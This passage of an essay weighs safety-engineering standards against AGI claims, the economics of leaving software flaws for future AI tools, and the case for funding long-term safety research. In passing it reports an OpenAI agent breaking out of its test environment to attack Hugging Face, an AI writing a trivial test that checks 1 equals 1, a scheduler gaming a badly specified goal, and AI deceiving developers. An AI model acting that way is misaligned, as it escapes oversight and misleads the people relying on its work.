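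The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that engineers can evaluate a system with specific applications by standard principles, but that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety", as they put it in the abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. Engineers test a product under its normal operating conditions, and a system meant to act in any environment has no such conditions. The paper is mainly about what they see as the roots of AGI in eugenics, but the point about testing doesn't depend on that history.

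In *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who fears that AGI could wipe out humanity, contrasts AGI with a bridge. A bridge has a specification. It must not fall down, or sway more than a set amount under a given load of traffic and wind. Byrnes imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did, and that would be valuable because nobody had to tell it what to do. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how Bezos should run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed.

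Byrnes therefore agrees with Gebru and Torres that AGI has no specification of the usual kind. But he concludes that the rigorous methods behind bridges and spacecraft are "the bare minimum", because the first AGIs to act freely in the world will have to behave well without a trial run. He admits he doesn't know how to apply those methods, and says AI companies generally lack the ability, culture, time and even desire to do so. The AI Now Institute says the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, but Byrnes, at least, wants stricter engineering than the companies practise.

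### Testing a dictation program and testing everything

Suppose the hospital wants software that types letters as doctors dictate them. Its engineers can specify that one adult will speak English into a particular microphone in a consulting room. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number spoken. If a doctor speaks 1,000 words and the program gets 12 wrong, drops five and adds three, the rate is 2%. The engineers can set a maximum rate and repeat the test with different accents and noise levels.

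They also need to ask which mistakes could hurt a patient. Typing "fifty" for "fifteen" is a single wrong word, but in a dose it could be fatal. The plan might therefore allow at most one wrong dose in 10,000. To be 95% confident of meeting that limit, the testers need about 30,000 dictated doses without an error, because a program with an error rate of one in 10,000 would pass that test only 5% of the time. This is expensive but possible. The hospital could also have the program read every dose back to the doctor.

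Engineers can't begin a test plan for a system meant to do anything, because they don't know what requests to expect or, often, what a correct answer would be. They could list the cases to test, but 50 occupations with 20 tasks each, ten kinds of user and ten sets of conditions already make 100,000 combinations. At 30,000 trials each, that is three billion trials, and anything missing from the list remains untested. A random sample of tasks would require fewer trials, but engineers would learn very little about rare and deadly errors from the average result.

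So nobody can certify such a system as safe for every use, but the hospital only needs it to be safe for dictation. It can restrict a general model to dictation and run the dictation tests on it. It might need one extra test, because a general model could write a fluent sentence that the doctor never said, which is harder to notice than gibberish. Khlaaf proposed much the same approach in 2023, recommending a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model. She borrowed the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, meaning a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm.

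A broad goal can therefore coexist with specific tests, as in Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests of general models. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that someone might find a version of the AGI goal that avoids their traps. But they argue that people usually want AGI because it unites the field behind one vision, which displaces more specific aims, and that the word attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. These may be good reasons for researchers to choose other goals, but a company pursuing AGI can still test its product.

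The harder problem is keeping the system to its tested use. A company that sells a chatbot to the public doesn't know whether the next customer will ask for a poem or a drug dose, and an agent chooses many of its own steps. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face was supposed to stay inside a test environment. In a comment on his article, Byrnes compares using a system outside its tested conditions to driving a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but perhaps 10% reliable, or not reliable at all, in cold rain.

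### What "safety" means to engineers and to AI companies

In safety engineering, a safe system doesn't harm people, property or the environment. AI researchers often use "safety" to mean alignment, which is getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match human values. Khlaaf argues that alignment is a kind of requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety engineers also ask what harm the system could cause even when it meets that requirement. For example, a delivery robot that takes the shortest route, as required, may run into a child.

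Engineers begin with hazards, the conditions that could lead to harm, and rate each by its likelihood and severity. They then decide how much risk is tolerable and add protection to get down to that level. Suppose a boiler would reach a dangerous pressure once a year, and the regulator tolerates one explosion in 5,000 years. The relief valve has to cut the risk 5,000-fold, so it may fail at most 0.02% of the times it is needed. Industry standards sort such targets into four safety integrity levels. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give these ranges:

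| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The boiler needs a level 3 valve. An AI agent that succeeded nine times in ten would only just reach level 1 as a protective device.

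Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing what it refers to. Their main example is the safety case, traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. They say Google DeepMind uses safety cases to set targets, when a target should come from what society is willing to tolerate. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, for example, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought engineers should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept. AI companies instead promise that their models won't "cause large-scale catastrophe", without saying what would count as one or what probability would be too high.

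This could lower standards in two ways. Officials who buy AI for the armed forces may see the words "safety case" and assume the product has passed checks it never underwent. Politicians may also start to see safety as a distraction. The US vice president, JD Vance, said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as "reliable power plants". Khlaaf and Myers West point out that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering.

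Other safety engineers agree that the methods differ. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found that safety cases for advanced AI are mostly based on tests of a finished model that turned up nothing dangerous. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. But Feakins and colleagues think AI developers can correct this. They sketch a better safety case for two hazards, an AI that deceives its developers and an AI that helps somebody make weapons of mass destruction. Traditional methods can evidently handle some of the dangers that Khlaaf and Myers West call speculative. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case merely to justify a decision already made, a problem that older industries have had too.

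Not everyone who worries about advanced AI has turned away from engineering. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls safety and reliability engineering "particularly relevant", and lists tools such as backup defences and keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. These methods are much easier to recommend than to follow. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects that treating AI safety as a branch of engineering excludes research that prevents harm by other means. This is a reasonable defence of using the word "safety" more broadly, as long as nobody mistakes such research for a safety assessment of a product.

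Khlaaf conceded in 2023 that the old methods don't transfer neatly to AI. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, but a machine-learning model fails in new and unpredictable ways, and methods for proving ordinary code correct don't work on it. AI companies can fairly say they didn't abandon a working standard for their products, because none existed. That is a decent defence for a chatbot that drafts emails, but the lack of a usable standard is a reason not to install an AI product in a weapon or a power station.

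It is also unclear how much the pursuit of AGI is to blame for lower engineering standards. Ordinary office software never had to meet safety integrity levels either. Khlaaf and Myers West blame talk of existential risk and of an AI race with China for the rush into military use, but generals may want AI quickly simply because they think it will help them win.

### Doubts that events have overtaken

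In 2025 several of these critics also doubted that AI was heading towards AGI. The AI Now Institute cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also mentioned, as a cautionary tale, the Strategic Computing programme, an American push for general advances in AI in the 1980s. Salvaggio called the evidence of a path to AGI "flimsy" and attributed many apparent improvements to design tricks that win users' trust.

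Design tricks can't explain why AI now writes so much working code, but some critics haven't changed their views. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), call it a scandal that the 1990s dream of superintelligence still shapes debate. For software, what these systems can do matters more than whether they count as intelligent.

This progress weakens the AI Now Institute's argument about postponement most, because promises of future improvement are less of an excuse when the improvement keeps arriving. The argument still applies to the harm that faults do in the meantime. Salvaggio's explanation of the improvements looks wrong, but his worry about misplaced trust may have become more pressing, since people are probably quicker to trust a system that improves every few months. Khlaaf and Myers West objected to "the speculative ascription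 of autonomy" to AI models, but since the attack on Hugging Face, checking whether a model might break out of its test environment has become ordinary hazard analysis.

The arguments about vague goals, untestable scope and failure rates don't depend on doubts about AI's capabilities. "AGI" is as ambiguous a goal for a powerful system as for a weak one, and each new ability adds uses that need testing. A protective device that fails too often is unacceptable however intelligent it is.

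The same is true of Narayanan and Kapoor's position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues criticised the belief that superintelligence will remove every organisational and regulatory obstacle, writing that people who hold it often ignore those obstacles because an all-powerful AI would make them irrelevant. This is close to the argument about postponement, but Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI is transformative. They are just as critical of people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

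Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one, and they call resilience "the most neglected component today". A resilient hospital, for example, has recent backups and clerks who can book appointments by phone when the computers fail. These precautions help whether an old booking system or a very advanced AI causes the failure, but a manager who expects AI to solve everything within a year has little reason to pay for them now.

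## The case for leaving some flaws to better tools

A manager may have good reason to leave a fault for future AI to repair. If the same repair will soon cost a fraction as much, paying for it today can be a waste. Scientists made this argument about faster computers long before programmers made it about AI. Simple arithmetic shows when it holds.

### What Boris Cherny advised

Cherny gave his advice to build for the model six months away in *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, an episode of Y Combinator's Lightcone podcast released on February 17, 2026. The 10 to 20% gain that he weighed against waiting came from "scaffolding", his word for all the code in an AI product that isn't the model itself. Suppose a model often fails to test a program after changing it. Engineers can write code that prompts it to run the tests, or they can wait for a model that runs them unprompted.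 Cherny argued that the next model usually wipes out the gain from such code, so a team that waits gets the same improvement without the extra work.

Cherny also warned that a company that perfects its product for today's model may lose to a competitor that built for the next one. A framed copy of "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, hangs near his team's desks. Cherny took it to mean that general models always beat specialised ones, and drew from it the rule "never bet against the model".

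The bet has mostly succeeded. In June 2026, Cherny said that Claude Code was now "100% written by Claude Code", according to Fortune (2026). A month later, Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reported that the team had cut the product's standing instructions to its newest models by 80%. Earlier models had needed worked examples, but the new ones did better without them, so an engineer who had spent the spring polishing the examples would have wasted the effort. Cherny has predicted dates less well. He told his interviewers that a year earlier he would have given the terminal, the plain text window where Claude Code first ran, about three more months, but people were still using it.

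In the same interview, Cherny recalled searching by hand for a memory leak, a fault that makes a program use more and more memory. A colleague asked Claude Code to find the leak, and it did so before Cherny, who had underestimated the model he already had.

In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), Cherny was firm that teams should keep their code clean and finish their migrations. He said that when a team abandons a migration halfway, the code contains both old and new ways of doing the same job, and a new employee or an AI model may pick the wrong one. Before joining Anthropic, he led work on code quality at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg had ordered every engineer to spend 20% of their time on technical debt. Meta's analysis suggested that code quality added a double-digit percentage to engineers' productivity.

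These two pieces of advice are consistent because a missing piece of scaffolding lowers performance slightly for a few months, whereas messy code slows down everyone who works on it, every day.

### What a month of waiting costs

Suppose the hospital could repair its booking system today for $120,000, and double bookings cost it $4,000 a month in clerks' time. Suppose also that better AI tools halve the price of the repair every eight months. These numbers and those in later examples about the hospital and its suppliers are illustrative.

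In the first month, the repair gets about $10,000 cheaper while the fault costs $4,000, so the hospital saves money by waiting. But each month's price drop is smaller than the last. After 11 months, the repair costs about $46,000 and is getting cheaper by only about $4,000 a month, the same amount the fault costs. After that, waiting costs the hospital more than it saves.

| Months of waiting | Cost of the fault so far | Price of the repair | Total |
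|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| 4 | $16,000 | $85,000 | $101,000 |
| 8 | $32,000 | $60,000 | $92,000 |
| 11 | $44,000 | $46,000 | $90,000 |
| 16 | $64,000 | $30,000 | $94,000 |
| 24 | $96,000 | $15,000 | $111,000 |
| 32 | $128,000 | $7,500 | $135,500 |

To write this as a formula, let C be the price of the repair today, r the rate at which it falls, h the monthly cost of the flaw and t the number of months the hospital waits. The total cost is

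ht + C·e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. For a price that halves every eight months, r is ln 2 divided by 8, or about 0.087. At the start, the price falls at a rate of rC a month, so waiting pays only if rC is greater than h. Here rC is about $10,400, well above $4,000. The total is lowest when the price is falling by exactly h a month, which happens at

t = ln(rC/h)/r

or about 11 months.

At that point the repair costs h/r, about $46,000, and the hospital should go ahead even though next year's tools will be better. A manager who always waits for better tools will never repair anything. After about 27 months of waiting, the hospital will have lost more to the fault than it could ever save by delaying the repair.

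The case for waiting also depends on tools improving quickly. If programmers' productivity doubles only every six years, as Kurzweil estimated in 2001, the price of this repair falls by about $1,200 a month at first, and the hospital should repair the fault immediately. So if the programmers Lanier complained about in 2000 were leaving flaws for better tools to fix, they would have been wrong to wait, except where the flaws did almost no harm.

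### The astronomers' version

In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, when an astronomer with a very long calculation should wait for a faster computer instead of starting immediately. They were half joking, but the mathematics is sound. They assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months, following Moore's Law, and that the astronomer can afford one computer.

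Suppose a calculation would take N months on a computer bought today. An astronomer who waits s months can buy a faster one and finish the calculation in N·2^(−s/18) months. Adding the wait gives a total of

s + N·2^(−s/18)

and the best wait is 26·ln(N/26) months. The number 26 is 18 divided by ln 2, the time in months that computing power takes to grow by a factor of e. If the calculation would take less than 26 months, the astronomer should start now. If it would take 41.2 months, the astronomer should take a year off, buy a new computer and finish 26 months later, about three months sooner than by starting at once.

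This is the hospital's formula with time in place of money. Each month of waiting adds one month, so h is 1, and N replaces the price of the job.

Other scientists took the result seriously. *Computational Asteroseismology* cites it as a rule against using current technology for any computation longer than 26 months. It describes a project whose specially built parallel computer soon looked slow beside newer processors. *Simulations* (2012) also treats computing time as falling exponentially, but warns that Moore's Law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

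The astronomers had an easier problem than the hospital, because delaying a calculation harms only the people waiting for the answer, and the calculation doesn't grow in the meantime. Even so, waiting saved them only about 8% of the time in the 41-month example.

### How a belief changes the decision

So far, we have assumed that the hospital manager knows the tools will improve. Suppose instead that there is a probability p that the price will halve every eight months, and that otherwise it will stay at $120,000. The expected price then initially falls by p times $10,400 a month, so waiting is worthwhile only if p is greater than h/(rC), which is about 38%.

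Two managers with the same budget and the same software fault can therefore rationally make opposite choices. One who thinks the chance of better tools is 30% should repair the fault now, while one who thinks it is 90% should wait almost ten months. This is the effect Lanier suspected, since the second manager leaves the fault in place only because of a belief about AI. But that manager need not have contempt for users, and waiting would be just as rational if the belief were about a cheaper contractor.

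If the tools don't improve, the second manager will have spent about $39,000 on double bookings and still have to pay $120,000. A sensible manager would notice sooner. Suppose it becomes clear after two months whether the tools are getting better. The hospital will have lost $8,000 if they aren't, and will eventually save about $30,000 by continuing to wait if they are. Waiting two months to find out is therefore worthwhile if the chance of improvement is above about 21%.

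The forecast does not have to be very accurate either. If the price takes 16 months to halve instead of eight, and the manager still waits 11 months as planned, the total is about $118,500, slightly less than the cost of repairing the fault today. This tolerance for delay matters because Todd found that what AI company leaders promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

### Debt that gets cheaper to repay

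Several programmers have made the same argument about technical debt in general. In *Stop worrying about technical debt* (July 2026), Graham wrote that a year earlier, using AI to write code had sped up the work but left a mess to deal with later. One AI had written a test to check that 1 equals 1. Graham argued that models had since become much better at testing and cleaning up code, so technical debt now lasts only "until the next model comes out". Graham still worries about a program's basic architecture, which is hard to change later, and about code so tangled that neither a person nor an AI can follow it.

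In *You're Not Taking On Enough Tech Debt*, SingulariTea compares progress in AI to a fall in interest rates, which makes borrowing more attractive. When Moore's Law was reliable, programmers worked on features rather than speed because they expected faster chips to make up the difference. Lanier complained about this attitude, but SingulariTea considers it a reasonable response to incentives and recommends becoming a slightly worse coder, except when writing software for a rocket.

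Duffield (2026), in *Negative-interest tech debt*, considers technical debt that grows. Suppose the booking system stores each patient's full name as a single piece of text. Every new form and letter that relies on this makes it harder to split the name into two parts later. Duffield thinks AI may improve fast enough to make even this kind of repair easier over time, which would give the debt a negative interest rate. Companies that believe this should spend more time on new features, and many already do, though Duffield calls it a gamble.

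A negative interest rate isn't enough to justify waiting, however. Suppose the hospital's engineers keep adding code that depends on the faulty part of the booking system, which makes the repair 6% more expensive every month, while better tools make it 8.3% cheaper. Together, these changes cut the price by 2.8% a month, so the interest rate is negative. But waiting the first month saves only about $3,400 on the repair, less than the $4,000 the fault costs, so the hospital should repair it now. With these numbers, waiting saves money only if the dependent code adds less than about 5.5% a month to the price.

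The essays contain little about h, perhaps because they are mainly about ugly code. A clumsy function that works correctly and nobody needs to change does almost no harm, so it can wait indefinitely. A function that gives two patients the same appointment does harm until it is fixed, even if an AI could one day repair both functions equally easily.

Willison's *AI should help us produce better code* starts from the same fall in prices but reaches the opposite conclusion. Many repairs are simple but tedious, such as changing a badly chosen name everywhere it appears or splitting up a file of several thousand lines. AI agents can now make these repairs in the background, so cheaply that Willison recommends "a zero tolerance attitude" to minor flaws.

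The formula supports this advice for small repairs. If an agent can fix a flaw for $100 today and the price halves every eight months, waiting a month saves less than $9. A flaw that costs its users more than that over the month should be fixed now. AI progress is thus a reason to postpone only repairs that are still expensive, and to make them once they become cheap. Graham seems to agree in practice. Whenever a new frontier model comes out, Graham first has it search the company's code for problems that older models missed and fix them.

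### When somebody else pays for the wait

Suppose a software company, rather than the hospital, maintains the booking system. The fault now costs $15,000 a month, but the company bears only $3,000 of that, in support calls. Hospitals and patients bear the rest.

For everyone taken together, the company should repair the fault immediately, at a cost of $120,000, because the fault costs them $15,000 a month and a month's delay saves only $10,400 at first. But the company bears only $3,000 of that monthly loss, so it waits 14 months. It then spends about $78,000 in all, $42,000 less than on an immediate repair. Its customers and their patients lose about $172,000 in the meantime, which brings the total cost to about $250,000.

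The company was right about AI, and a better forecast would not have changed its decision, but a contract that made it pay for double bookings would have. This is a more serious problem for the optimists than the risk of a wrong forecast, because software companies often bear only a small part of the harm their bugs cause.

It is even easier to get h wrong for security flaws. If a vulnerability has a 1% chance each month of leading to a $1 million break-in, it costs $10,000 a month on average. But in most months it costs nothing, so a manager who goes by last month's losses will think the repair can wait. The average cost may also rise in the meantime, since tools that are better at repairing vulnerabilities can also help attackers find them.

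### The "subprime" objection

In *The Subprime Technical Debt Crisis*, One Happy Fellow accepts that postponing repairs is rational for people who expect a much better model every few months. But they then rush out features until their code is as complicated as current tools can handle. Each new model repairs some of the debt but also lets them add features even faster. Eventually the models stop improving so quickly, leaving millions of lines of code that no person or tool understands. One Happy Fellow compares this to subprime mortgages, many of which borrowers could repay only if house prices kept rising.

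A slowdown in AI would do limited harm to a team that had only left one old fault unrepaired. If the price of the hospital's repair stopped falling after four months, at about $85,000, a manager who noticed would do the repair then, for a total of about $101,000. A manager who waited the full 11 months anyway would pay about $129,000, only $9,000 more than for an immediate repair.

New technical debt is more dangerous. Suppose a team takes one shortcut a month for two years, each of which would cost $20,000 to fix with today's tools. If that price halves every eight months, the team can fix all 24 at the end for $60,000, but if the tools stop improving after the first eight months, the total is $240,000. It is higher still if, as One Happy Fellow expects, the shortcuts have become so entangled that each change creates more bugs than it fixes.

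AI progress hasn't levelled off so far, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests it has sped up. But the collapse One Happy Fellow predicts could happen without a plateau, if debt grows faster than the tools improve. Duffield accepts that some companies may become unable to ship anything new, and Graham says AI-written code still needs review. They disagree with One Happy Fellow mostly about how fast debt grows compared with how fast the tools improve. None of the three measures this, though studies of AI-written code have begun to.

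### A repair that became cheap

Bun, a large program for running JavaScript, has already gone through something like what the optimists describe. It has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code depends on it. For years it had memory leaks and crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), traced many of them to the difficulty of managing memory by hand in Zig, the language he had used. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many mistakes in managing memory before the program can run.

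Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to rewrite it in Rust, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime, and he says the team would never have done that. In May 2026 he completed the rewrite in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Orosz compares this to a year's base salary for one engineer at a mid-tier company. At that salary, the three engineers would have cost about $500,000.

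The new version fixed 128 bugs that remained in the previous one, according to an extract from Sumner's post on the link blog skybrian. The rewrite also introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, while Rust's equivalent skips it in the released version of a program. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used a model the company had not yet released, so few other teams could have done the same at the time.

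Before this model was available, Sumner's team was already testing every change for memory errors, feeding Bun random input around the clock to provoke crashes, and fixing bugs one at a time. They had also started to introduce safer ways of handling memory in Zig. Users benefited from these smaller repairs while the big one was not yet feasible.

That earlier work also made the rewrite possible. Bun had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that didn't depend on either Zig or Rust, so the same tests could show whether the new version behaved like the old one. Orosz thinks that AI speeds up such migrations only when a project is already well engineered, and that the migrations need an engineer who knows the code very well. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison that he now favours rewrites when there is a good test suite. He added that existing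 code may be the only complete record of what a program is supposed to do.

The hospital's position is much worse because nobody there understands the part of the program that needs rewriting. The cost of repairing it may therefore fall more slowly than the examples assume. The manager can reduce this problem by having clerks and engineers write down now what the system should do in every case they know of, and turn that into tests for a future AI's code to pass.

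The manager can also reduce the cost of waiting. Suppose a $6,000 program lists double bookings every night so that clerks can phone patients before they travel, and this cuts the cost of the fault from $4,000 a month to $1,000. The best time for the full repair is then about 27 months away, and the total cost, including the program, falls from about $90,000 to about $45,000.

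## The case for paying for long-term safety research

People who want more money for long-term safety research think it has to start years before the danger appears, because if superintelligence escapes human control, nobody may be left to correct the mistake. A hospital, by contrast, can put off repairing its booking system, because double bookings do about the same harm every month and the hospital will still exist when the repair gets cheap. Supporters add that the stakes are enormous and that few people do this work, so each extra researcher makes more of a difference.

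### Extinction as a priority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument about the stakes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He calls a risk existential if it threatens to wipe out humanity early or permanently ruin its prospects. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit saw a bigger difference between the two wars than between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first could rebuild a civilisation that might last another billion years.

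Bostrom calculated that if the Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, about 10^16 (ten million billion) people have yet to live. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives on average.

He expected governments and markets to spend too little on preventing human extinction. A country that pays for prevention protects every other country for free, and most of the people who would benefit haven't been born. In 2012, he found fewer academic papers on human extinction than on dung beetles.

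Extra funding can do more good in a neglected field. If every doubling of a field's size brings the same benefit, one more researcher in a field of 100 does as much good as 100 more in a field of 10,000. But a field may also be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, and then an extra researcher may achieve very little.

Supporters of longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, openly want to move resources. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) write in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that longtermism, if correct, would call for major shifts of money and attention. They don't say whether any of that money or attention should come from repairing software.

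### Russell's reply to Lanier

When Lanier dismissed fears of AI as mythology in 2014, Stuart Russell answered in a short piece called "Of Myths and Moonshine". He gave the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 described hopes of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that experts who declare a technology impossible may be wrong within hours.

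Russell picked this example with hindsight, and many promised technologies never arrived. Szilard took more than five years to get from the idea to a demonstration of uranium fission, so people had some time to prepare even for this famous surprise.

Russell's main argument is that the danger comes from machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of a badly specified goal, whether or not they are conscious. If a goal mentions only some of the things a machine can change, the machine will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a hospital tells an AI scheduler to fill as many appointments as possible. It might split one visit into four, or book frail patients at five in the morning, because nobody told it that patients' time and sleep matter. A more capable scheduler would find more ways like these to raise the count.

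Lanier had argued that people should worry about killer drones and ignore whatever software directs them. Russell pointed out that a machine connected to the internet can already reach billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure. He accepted that nobody had proved AI would be disastrous, but thought a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" was enough to justify action. This is a good answer to the point about drones, but it doesn't address Lanier's other complaint, that belief in AI makes people put up with bad programs.

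Russell wanted alignment to be a normal part of AI research, as containment is of fusion research, rather than a separate field devoted to the far future. He noted that even fairly unintelligent machines need it if they work around people. In Noema's interview *Human-Compatible AI*, he said he wanted machines to "give me the right pizza" and not "accidentally destroy the human race". He talked about human preferences rather than values because "values" makes people think of moral dilemmas.

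Stuart Russell's book "Human Compatible" (2019) proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 70% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 30% chance of losing them 10. Going ahead is worth 4 points on average. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and can stop the machine, the average rises to 7, because the plan goes ahead only when it is good. A machine that is certain about its goal gains nothing by letting people switch it off. The argument also fails if the owner can't tell a good plan from a bad one, which is likely to happen more often as machines get more capable.

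Russell discusses sceptics at length in his book and treats some of them without much respect, according to *Book Review* (2020) on the blog Slate Star Codex. Kevin Kelly, for example, argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that a machine could exceed people in all the dimensions that matter.

### Why start before the danger appears

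People usually make technology safer by watching it fail, limiting the damage and preventing a repeat. Bostrom argued that this doesn't work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. In talks, Russell has asked when people should start worrying about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2066. When critics compared fear of superintelligence to fear of overpopulation on Mars, he replied that companies were in effect spending billions to move humanity to Mars with no plan for what people would breathe.

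Suppose that making superintelligence safe takes ten years of research, and that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years. If the research starts now, it has a 25% chance of finishing too late. If it starts in ten years, the chance is 50%. Waiting for better evidence about the arrival date therefore makes it more likely that the research will finish too late, even though the danger may be decades away.

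If superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2028, as some forecasts predict, a ten-year programme that starts today would finish too late to help unless somebody also slows AI down. The lead-time argument then supports research that began years ago and projects that can finish in months.

Many AI researchers have supported more safety work in general. In January 2015, Russell drafted an open letter calling for more research to make increasingly capable AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people signed it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). In a survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% wanted the field to give safety a higher priority. But the survey defined safety as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends, so a researcher who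 cared only about today's unreliable products could have agreed.

### What $200 million would have to achieve

Suppose, for illustration, that $200 million a year goes to long-term safety research, and each year's spending lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, this saves 8,000 lives on average, at $25,000 each. If the spending lowers the chance by only one in a billion, it saves eight lives on average, at $25 million each.

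The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. To match that, the research would have to cut the chance of extinction by five in a million.

The same $200 million could go to preventing software failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies (the largest in America by revenue), excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. Spending $200 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of another such outage by 3.7 percentage points, for example from 10% to 6.3%. A smaller cut would be enough if we counted losses to everyone outside the Fortune 500, which the estimate leaves out.

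Comparing lives with dollars requires a common unit. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. At $50,000 a year and 40 remaining years, a life is worth $2 million. The research then pays for itself if it saves 100 lives on average, which requires lowering the chance of extinction by about one in 80 million. A reduction of one in a million would return $80 for every dollar spent, and a reduction of one in a billion would return eight cents.

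Both projects can be worth their cost, so a funder has to ask where the next dollar does more. Suppose the first $200 million of reliability work cuts the yearly chance of a huge outage from 10% to 5%, which reduces expected losses by $270 million. If a second $200 million cuts the chance only from 5% to 4%, it reduces expected losses by $54 million, and the money should go elsewhere. Safety research presumably has diminishing returns too, but nobody knows how quickly they set in.

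A charity also has less reason to expect companies to pay for preventing extinction than for making software reliable. CrowdStrike's customers can demand better testing and take their business elsewhere if they don't get it, but no company has customers who pay it to prevent extinction. Some reliability work has the same problem, such as maintaining free software that thousands of companies use and few pay for.

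### Probabilities that nobody can measure

The calculation depends on whether the probability is one in a million or one in a billion, and researchers can't determine which by experiment. Bostrom admitted that estimates of existential risk, often 10 to 20% for this century, rely heavily on subjective judgement. But he argued that a risk isn't negligible just because it's hard to measure. For example, a person who can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion has good reason to stay out.

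Bostrom also warned that a reassuring analysis may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake. If the true chance of disaster in that case is one in 10,000, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in ten million, 100 times the original estimate.

These are good reasons to take the danger seriously, but they concern the size of the risk. A funder needs to know how much a particular grant would reduce it, and a few hundred researchers may barely be able to change a large risk. The comparison to a lion in a cave doesn't address this, because staying out of the cave would obviously avoid the danger.

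### When future lives swamp everything else

Counting future people makes almost any present problem look trivial. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives an early example, in which including a billion years of future lives makes the loss from destroying the Earth ten million times greater and so lowers the acceptable risk to far below one in 10^22 a year. Bostrom's largest estimates of the number of future lives, which include minds running on computers, are much higher still. On that scale, spending a dollar on a hospital's booking system could never be justified if that dollar might instead reduce the chance of extinction at all.

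Another way to reach this result is to treat extinction as infinitely bad. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that any chance of permanent ruin, however small, then outweighs every finite benefit, and that cost-benefit analysis no longer works. But almost everything has some tiny chance of contributing to extinction, surely including unreliable software in a missile warning system. If every such chance is infinitely bad, a funder can't use this reasoning to choose between paying for alignment research and paying to debug that system.

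In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts that future lives count but objects to the arithmetic. Bostrom's 10^16 people will live only if humanity survives ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of that, humanity must keep its risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. A seemingly tiny reduction in total risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, which is mostly up to people who haven't been born.

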